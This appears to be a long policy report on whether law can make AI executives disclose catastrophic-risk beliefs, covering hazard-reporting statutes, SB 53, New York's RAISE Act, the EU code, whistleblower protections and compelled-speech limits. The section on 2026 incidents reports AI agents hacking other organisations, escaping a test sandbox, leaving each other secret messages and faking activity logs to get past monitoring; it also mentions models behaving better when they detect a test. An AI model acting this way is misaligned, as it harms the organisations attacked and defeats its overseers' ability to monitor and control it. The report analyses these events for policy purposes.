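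An executive might therefore prefer to keep his fears out of the board's papers, but this would be risky for his directors. Weil Gotshal's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quotes Zurn's conclusion that a court can infer that helpful evidence "does not exist" if it is missing from the records a company produces. If a board discussed catastrophic risk but wrote nothing down, a court could infer that the discussion never happened.

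Lawsuits can reach much more private material. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the company's nonprofit mission. His lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors before they fired Altman. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever had sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

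They also obtained Brockman's diary. In 2017, while OpenAI's founders were discussing whether to create a for-profit company, he worried about telling Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit. He wrote, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". OpenAI said Musk had taken the diary out of context. The entry was already public by May 2026, when Musk lost because the jury found that he had sued too late.

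Brockman was writing about corporate structure, but a similar entry about catastrophic risk would give a plaintiff the private statement needed for a fraud case.

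## Right-to-know and hazard-reporting laws

A board that learns about a danger can usually keep it inside the company. American law, however, requires companies to tell outsiders about toxic chemicals and faulty consumer products, even if nobody asks. These laws were not written for AI, but companies have had to follow them for decades, and researchers have studied whether some of them work.

### Five laws

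In December 1984, gas from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby and knew little about the chemicals stored there. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Under the act's Toxics Release Inventory, factories report how much of each listed chemical they release, but they don't have to say how dangerous the releases are. The EPA publishes the figures.

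The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires chemical manufacturers to classify the hazards of what they sell and send buyers a safety data sheet, which covers toxicity, protective clothing, first aid and other matters. Employers must keep the sheets where workers can read them. Manufacturers must consider all existing evidence when they classify a chemical, but OSHA's hazard communication standard doesn't require them to test it.

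California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm, unless the exposure is very small. For a carcinogen, the threshold is one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. Private citizens can sue violators and keep a quarter of the penalty.

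Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report dangerous defects in ordinary goods, from toys to air conditioners. The reports go to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which mostly keeps them confidential. In its guidance, the CPSC says the duty applies even if the product hasn't hurt anyone, and it advises companies to report when in doubt.

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has the broadest trigger. A company must tell the EPA if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. In its guidance, the EPA (2003) tells companies not to wait for conclusive proof. They should consider how serious and how likely the effect is, and ignore the chemical's economic benefits. If the effect is cancer, birth defects or death, the likelihood of exposure matters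 relatively little.

Section 8(e) also applies to individuals. An employee who can appreciate what the information means must report it to the EPA, unless she has reported it through a proper internal company procedure. The company must then tell her in writing whether it informed the EPA. If it didn't, it must remind her that she can do so herself. The officers in charge of reporting remain personally liable.

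| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | A plant with ten or more full-time employees makes or uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical | The EPA and the state, then the public | July 1, for the previous year | About $70,000 a day |
| Hazard communication standard | Workers could be exposed to a hazardous chemical | Buyers and workers | With the first shipment, and before the work starts | About $16,500, or ten times that if wilful |
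| Proposition 65 | A business exposes people to a listed chemical above the threshold | The people exposed | Before the exposure | $2,500 a day for each violation |
| Section 8(e) | Information reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | The EPA | 30 days, or at once in an emergency | About $50,000 a day |
| Section 15(b) | Information reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a hazardous defect or could kill or seriously injure someone | The CPSC | 24 hours, after up to ten working days of investigation | $120,000 per violation, up to $17.15 million for a related series |

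Simon Chu and Charley Loh, who ran the dehumidifier importer Gree USA, went to trial for failing to report a hazard under section 15(b). By September 2012 they knew that the Chinese-made machines could catch fire, but they kept selling them and didn't tell the CPSC for at least six months. In June 2025 a judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison for conspiracy and failure to report, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. Both appealed (Cooley, 2025). Silence usually isn't enough for fraud liability, but section 15(b) creates a duty to report. Chu and Loh's knowledge was much firmer than a forecast, though, because they had reports of actual fires and failed tests.

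### DuPont's missing blood tests

DuPont began using PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, at a factory near Parkersburg, West Virginia, in 1951. In 1981 it tested pregnant workers and their babies and found that PFOA crossed the placenta. It also found PFOA in local tap water at levels above its own safety guideline. DuPont reported neither finding to the EPA.

The agency learned about both in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents by suing DuPont on behalf of local residents. It began proceedings in 2004 and eventually alleged eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e).

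The EPA (2013) calculated the largest possible penalty in a memorandum on the case. The placenta results were almost 20 years late, and the maximum daily fine had risen in 1997 from $25,000 to $27,500. For that violation alone, the total was

$$5{,}709 \times \$25{,}000 + 1{,}495 \times \$27{,}500 = \$183{,}837{,}500.$$

DuPont settled all eight in December 2005 for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for research and school chemistry projects. ENR reported that it did so "without any admission of liability".

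The EPA had reasons to accept so little. DuPont was ready to argue that animal studies had already shown the same thing, so the human results were "merely confirmatory". If a judge had agreed that the delay hadn't directly disrupted the agency's work, the EPA's own policy would have cut the possible penalty from $184 million to about $6 million. A five-year time limit might instead have cut it to $16.6 million or ruled it out. The claim about tap water was weaker still, because the EPA had caused confusion about the rules during an amnesty programme in the 1990s.

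It was quite debatable whether DuPont had to report even a laboratory measurement, and a duty to report an executive's estimate of the risk from future AI systems would be far more debatable.

The settlement was the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, but it equaled less than four hours of DuPont's sales. Injured residents got more by suing; in 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 lawsuits. The EPA wrote in its memorandum that other companies submitted significantly more reports after it filed the case, which suggests that enforcement helped, though the agency was not a neutral judge of its own work.

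### Did publishing the figures reduce pollution?

The Toxics Release Inventory looked like a great success because reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994 (Bui 2005, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*). The law hadn't required anyone to release less, so embarrassment or nervous investors seemed likely to explain the drop.

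Economists tested the part about investors with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved on a given day, given how the whole market moved, and subtract that from the actual movement. If a share that usually tracks the market falls 0.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −1.5%. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day in 1989 when the EPA first released the figures. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

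Bui found a flaw in this method. All the figures came out on the same day, and shares in the same industry tend to move together. If the oil price had dropped that morning, every refiner's shares might have fallen, and a researcher would have counted that one event as dozens of separate reactions to the pollution figures. After Bui corrected for this, the losses of petroleum companies were no longer statistically significant. The correction doesn't settle the matter for other industries. But even a fall in share prices caused by the figures shows only that investors learned something, and companies with surprisingly high emissions may have had the easiest cuts to make.

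Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied what happened when the EPA added hundreds of chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants owned by private firms improved faster than those owned by publicly traded companies. Share prices can't explain the private firms' faster improvement, because their shares aren't publicly traded.

The 45% fall is hard to interpret too. Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so they may already have been falling. Companies also supply their own figures, and the government checked only about 50 plants in its quality surveys, so part of the reported fall may not be real. Bui compared refineries in places with stricter and looser rules, and concluded that much of the fall in their releases was a side effect of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Any effect of disclosure probably came from state and local governments using the figures to write tougher rules.

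That supports the democratic argument for disclosure fairly well, but the evidence that ordinary people act on the information is weaker. Bui and a co-author found no significant effect of the figures on house prices in Massachusetts, although Sanders, another economist, found that additional data changed households' beliefs about local pollution.

### Too many warnings

California's Proposition 65 encourages businesses to post warnings even when they aren't needed, because anyone can sue a business that omits a required warning and an extra one costs very little. The Los Angeles Times (2020) counted a record 829 settlements in 2018, worth $35 million, and reported that no public agency checks how many warnings businesses post. The state had to adopt a regulation in 2019 to keep cancer warnings off coffee.

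A 2016 Harvard paper, quoted by the journalist Lauren Kirchner, argued that the warnings fail "miserably at distinguishing between large and small risks". A label typically doesn't say how much of the chemical is in the product or how dangerous that amount is. The paper argued that people who see too many warnings about small risks won't react to one about a large risk. This is plausible, but the number of settlements doesn't measure whether people pay attention to the warnings. In experiments, shoppers still thought less of products that carried the warning and of the shops that sold them.

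The best study of whether Proposition 65 reduced people's exposure to chemicals found no special benefit for Californians. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, used blood and urine samples that the federal government collected from 1999 to 2016. They compared how levels of 11 chemicals changed in Californians and in everyone else after California added the chemicals to its Proposition 65 list during those years. After California listed BPA, an ingredient of some plastics, levels fell by roughly a third in California and 40% elsewhere, a difference that could easily have been chance. None of the other ten chemicals showed a significant difference.

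This method can't detect a benefit that the whole country shares. A company that changes its recipe because of Proposition 65 will usually sell the new version everywhere, so people in Ohio benefit as well. But a national decline could also have come from federal rules or bad publicity.

Interviews with companies suggest that Proposition 65 had some national effect. The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025) describes a study of 32 large manufacturers and retailers, in which more than three-quarters of those interviewed said the law had led them to reformulate products. More than 60% said this included products sold outside California. The companies were reporting their own good behaviour, and 32 businesses willing to talk may not be typical, but their answers fit the pattern Knox and colleagues found.

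Reformulating a product doesn't necessarily make it safe. After BPA was listed, its median level fell by 15%, but the level of BPS, an unlisted close relative, rose by 20%.

### Whether a belief would count

Proposition 65 requires a warning about a cancer risk of one in 100,000. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% is estimating a risk 20,000 times as large, but that estimate alone would trigger none of these five laws. They depend on a listed substance, a measured release, a study, a defect or an injury. The Proposition 65 threshold is also based on experiments and exposure data, neither of which exists for human extinction.

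Section 8(e) comes closest to covering a belief, because the duty to report depends on what conclusion the evidence reasonably supports. The executive's own conclusion doesn't settle that. A chief executive with an alarming study has to report it even if it doesn't worry them, but fear without data gives them nothing to report. The EPA also wants evidence that reliably links the harm to the chemical. Researchers can get such evidence for PFOA by giving it to rats and comparing them with rats that had none. They can't run a comparable experiment on whether a future AI system will escape human control, although they can test some of the abilities it would need.

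An AI version of section 8(e) would therefore require companies to report many of the reasons for an executive's fear, but not the fear itself. It would also cover reasons the executive had avoided thinking about. The EPA says that companies must report what a prudent person in their position would know, and that deliberately avoiding information is no excuse. But it doesn't require them to look for hazards, so an AI company could still avoid having to report some by running fewer tests.

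### A reporting rule for frontier AI

Congress could require a frontier developer to report any information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of its systems, including one still in development, poses a substantial risk of mass death or comparable damage. (Some states already require reports of certain AI incidents.) The rule might work like this:

| What the developer has | Does it have to report? | To whom, and when |
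|---|---|---|
| A test in which a model gives novices substantial help with making a pathogen | Yes | A federal AI office, within 30 days |
| Evidence that a model behaves better when it detects a test | Yes, if the developer relies on that test to rule out a catastrophe | The same office, within 30 days |
| An agent that has broken into another company's computers | Yes | The office and the victim, within 24 hours |
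| A forecast that the company used to approve a launch, buy insurance or set a safety budget | Yes, if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 1% | The office, within 30 days, with reasons |
| A chief executive's guess over dinner | No | Nobody |

The exact figure of 1% is arbitrary, but the threshold should be low. A 1% chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, and section 8(e) already gives great weight to the severity of an effect. The rule shouldn't consist only of a list of named tests, because developers could train their models to pass those tests without addressing similar dangers, much as manufacturers replaced BPA with the similar chemical BPS.

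The office should receive the full report and publish a summary without the hazardous details. Officials can separate serious reports from trivial ones far better than shoppers can sort labels, but only if the office has enough staff and a clear standard. If it received a report on each of the tens of thousands of AI incidents under investigation in September 2026, it could easily miss the few that mattered.

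Forecasts are the hardest part of the rule to design. If it covers only written forecasts, lawyers will tell everyone to stop writing them down, and the company will understand its own risks less well. The rule could instead require the chief executive and the head of safety each to submit a yearly risk estimate with reasons, or to explain why they can't give one. None of the five laws demands a personal opinion in this way, and such a requirement would be much easier to challenge as compelled speech than a duty to hand over test results.

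Fines would have to be far larger than those for consumer products, where the $17.15 million maximum is about 0.001% of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. A chief executive would probably worry more about the sentences in the Gree case, so the rule should follow section 8(e) and make named officers personally responsible for the reports. It should also copy the requirement to answer employees in writing. If Evan Hubinger reported that the company's tests couldn't detect the danger he feared most, Anthropic would have to pass his report to the government or tell him that it hadn't, and he could then go to the government himself.

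## Transparency laws for frontier AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a more demanding code of practice. None of these requires executives to reveal what they privately expect. But SB 53 forbids developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk, a ban that can cover their executives' public statements.

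### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

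- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Fifty casualties is a low threshold compared with human extinction, but the definition leaves out some risks that executives fear. It does not cover lawful activity by the federal government, which could exclude a disaster involving a military system. It also omits the gradual concentration of power, one of the two dangers Sam Altman named in September.

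A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

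All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

None of these documents has to contain a probability estimate or anyone's personal opinion. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so voters can't read them. Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

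### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about how much catastrophic risk their frontier models pose or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frontier AI frameworks.

The act doesn't require that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, as fraud law does, or that the statement was connected with trading in shares, as securities law does. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so an answer in an interview seems to count. It covers half-truths, because they mislead, but not silence, because a silent developer has made no statement.

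The ban applies to the developer, which in practice means the company. If a chief executive misleads an interviewer about his company's models, a court would probably treat his statement as the company's, and the company would pay the penalty. He could argue that he was only giving a personal view, but that would be hard to defend because he runs the company.

A better defence is that the executive's statement wasn't about his company's "frontier models". SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a system that nobody has started to build probably doesn't qualify. The act might therefore not apply to an executive who is terrified of future superintelligence but says on a podcast that he isn't worried about it. The defence would be weaker if he said that his company knew how to control its next generation of models, because that is a claim about how it manages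 catastrophic risk.

The act excuses a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone isn't enough. A chief executive who honestly believes his model is harmless, but never asked the people who tested it, could fail the second condition. But the exception is generous to anyone who gives a sincere estimate, since almost any figure could pass as reasonable.

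| What the chief executive tells an interviewer | What he privately thinks | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| He declines to answer | There is a 20% chance of catastrophe | No |
| "Our new model passed every safety test" | The tests can't detect the main danger | Probably, as a half-truth |
| "Our new model couldn't cause a catastrophe" | There is a 5% chance that it will | Almost certainly |
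| "Superintelligence doesn't worry me" | Systems that nobody has built could kill everyone | Probably not |

An analysis for the California Assembly lists the good-faith exception among the amendments that softened the bill. Another amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to the current $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek this penalty, and only from a large developer, so a smaller developer could break the ban without facing a penalty under the act.

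### New York and the European Union

New York legislators passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 that forbade misleading statements and omissions, but only in connection with the documents it required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

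Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California. It also adopts California's approach to misleading statements. Its main advantage is faster reporting. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains that developers will have 72 hours to report most critical incidents after determining that one has occurred. Members of the public can't sue under the act.

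The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice to show developers how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to it.

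Unlike either state, the code requires signatories to estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, in words or numbers, and to report the results to the EU's AI Office. In their frameworks, signatories must also estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk they have reached so far, and explain their assumptions. These are corporate forecasts, and a chief executive could privately disagree with them, but an official who reads one can at least ask the executive about it. The public may see only a summary.

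| | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Must the company estimate probabilities? | No | No | Yes, though not necessarily as numbers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

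### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' computers. The victims, the developers and reporters disclosed these incidents, but no company is known to have disclosed one because SB 53 required it.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it. It had detected and stopped the intrusion without help. On July 21, OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models soon afterwards. In early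 September, Mission Local wrote that Reuters had linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company hadn't disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

A company that suffers a data breach often has to tell the people affected, but no equivalent duty requires a company to tell the public when its AI commits the breach. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI did contact law enforcement and other authorities.

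On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told California legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or the 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

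Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably fell outside the fourth category too. Nobody then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also doubted that a hack with limited damage showed a materially greater risk of mass casualties.

In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research partly answered the first question when they reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. The increase in catastrophic risk is still debatable, but the case for a mandatory report was stronger by September than Snow's answer suggests.

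Even if a report had been mandatory, the state would have learned little from it, because a report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. METR and Redwood learned far more because OpenAI gave them access, but OpenAI set the terms. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May, and they agreed not to investigate how well the company had responded.

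On August 21, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to change SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would be an improvement, since SB 53 was written mostly to address harm to people and property. In November, Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

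### Enforcement so far

California has announced no penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied the accusation and that the attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the allegation embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Under the act, a company can choose and change its own safety framework, as long as it follows the framework and tells the truth about it.

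California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that he accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

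The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The alleged assurance is the kind of statement about managing risk that SB 53 covers.

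The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute instead of SB 53. Bonta had good reasons to rely on these older laws. They let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine. The Unfair Competition Law also has no good-faith exception for statements likely to deceive the public.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies are complying with SB 53, because the companies' reports to the state are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents.

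### Federal law and the White House accord

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but some politicians have repeatedly tried to stop states from passing their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose another attempt in the annual defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so California's SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

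SB 53 makes room for a federal replacement. If Washington adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict, California can let companies follow those instead.

For now the main federal measure is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which would set what the auditors check, are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

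Auditors could discover that a company's safety staff distrust its tests, or that managers ignored a warning. They could also check whether public claims match internal records, which would make it riskier to tell half-truths. But a chief executive may privately expect disaster even if the company's controls are excellent, and an audit of those controls might not reveal this. A company that leaves the accord faces no fine, although one that falsely claims to be keeping its promises could be sued for deception.

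### What employees can disclose

Employees often know what leaders haven't disclosed, and OpenAI once used exit agreements to keep them quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or mention the promise, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed he would lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms. OpenAI released former staff from them and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

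The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and William Saunders were among them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of AI's risks aren't yet regulated. They asked companies to make four commitments:

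1. They won't enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. They will let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism.
4. They won't punish staff who go public after other channels have failed, if the staff protect trade secrets.

SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that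 it would have punished the employee anyway.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer in another department who comes across an alarming memo has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who goes to the press. Jacob Coxon's post on X would not have been protected even if he had still worked at Anthropic.

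A private estimate of catastrophic risk, such as a 10% chance that some future system kills everyone, is a weak basis for a protected report because it is substantial but hardly specific. But if a chief executive tells the public that his new model can't cause a catastrophe and tells his safety team that he thinks it might, a member of that team could report him for breaking the ban on misleading statements. This makes the ban more useful than you would expect from its small penalty, since only insiders are likely to know about the contradiction.

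Other laws and bills cover more people or more kinds of disclosure. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report dangers as well as crimes, and would stop companies from making them sign away that protection. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. They can protect someone who goes public after officials fail to act on a report, or when the danger to the public is imminent.

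### Publishing leaders' estimates

Under several proposals, the public would learn more of what developers know. Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in Time magazine in 2024 that frontier developers should have to disclose new capabilities when they discover them, even in unreleased models, and publish their reasons for thinking their systems are safe. These disclosures would reveal many of the reasons for executives' fears, but not necessarily how afraid they are.

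A stronger rule would require each large developer to publish either its leaders' estimates of catastrophic risk or the forecasts it uses internally. The earlier proposal to have yearly estimates submitted to a federal office could achieve this if the office published them.

The best argument for publishing leaders' risk estimates is that current laws can miss the most important belief. The documents SB 53 requires, for example, need not mention Evan Hubinger's fear of future systems. Standard questions would also require everyone to define catastrophe and state the period their estimate covers, so readers could compare companies and see whose estimate had doubled in a year. If a leader gave the public a low figure and the board a high one, the two answers would provide the written contradiction that fraud cases usually lack.

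However, the numbers would be poor guides to the actual risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) favours using risk estimates to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, but advises companies not to rely mainly on them for decisions about particular models, because nobody can yet make them reliably. Publishing a figure might also reward complacency. Customers and investors may leave a company whose chief executive says 20% for one whose chief executive has thought less about the risk and so says 1%.

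Companies would also learn to manage the figure, with lawyers editing it and leaders matching whatever their rivals said. A duty to publish internal forecasts would discourage companies from making any, unless the law set a minimum for everyone, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for risk assessments.

An anonymous survey of safety staff would avoid some of these difficulties. Each year, an outside body could ask everyone who works on safety at each large developer the same few questions, then publish the range of answers with the main reasons. A cautious lawyer couldn't rewrite everyone's answers. If half of a company's safety team put the chance of catastrophe above 10% while its chief executive said 1%, the public would learn something important even if both figures were guesses.

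The survey wouldn't show what the chief executive believes, so he would still need to answer separately or explain why he couldn't. SB 53's good-faith exception would be a sensible model for liability, because it would protect an honest guess that turned out to be wrong but not a figure he invented to reassure people.

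## Free-speech limits on compelled risk statements

If a state ordered the head of every frontier developer to publish a yearly estimate of catastrophic risk, somebody would sue and probably win. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from silencing people, and courts also read it to limit compelled speech, which is speech the government requires a person or company to make.

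The classic case on compelled speech is *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), in which Jehovah's Witnesses objected to a rule that their children salute the flag, which they considered idolatry. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because officials may not make people profess what they don't believe. It later extended the right not to speak to companies, and to facts as well as beliefs. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell people, before asking for money, what share of their recent collections had reached charities. The Court held that the state couldn't force fundraisers to volunteer this figure, even though it was true and donors would have liked to know it.

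A chief executive required to publish his estimate of the probability of catastrophe has a stronger free-speech objection than the fundraisers did, because his figure is an opinion. But courts allow the government to require calorie counts on restaurant chains' menus, because commercial speech gets less protection than other speech.

### Three tests

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for laws like these.

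| Test | When courts apply it | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The interest is substantial, and the law directly advances it without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome |

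Governments rarely win under strict scrutiny and usually win under *Zauderer*, so the parties in these cases spend much of their argument on which test applies. The core of commercial speech is an offer to do business, such as an advertisement. Judges disagree about what else counts as commercial speech.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has little free-speech interest in withholding facts about his own terms.

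*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient *Zauderer* test harder to use. California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, some of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority said it wasn't questioning traditional health and safety warnings, but it didn't explain how to recognise one. Companies have since argued, often successfully, that a disclosure can be accurate and still too controversial for the lenient test.

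### Warnings and labels

In 2010, Congress told the SEC to make companies trace certain minerals used in their products, because sales of those minerals were funding war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If a company couldn't rule out that its minerals had helped armed groups there or in neighbouring countries, it had to state publicly that its products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free".

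In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck down that statement by two votes to one. The majority confined *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale. It also thought the phrase went beyond stating where a metal came from and made companies tell customers that their goods were morally tainted. Companies still had to investigate and file the rest of their reports. A law that made AI developers describe their models as "not proven safe for humanity" would probably meet the same objection.

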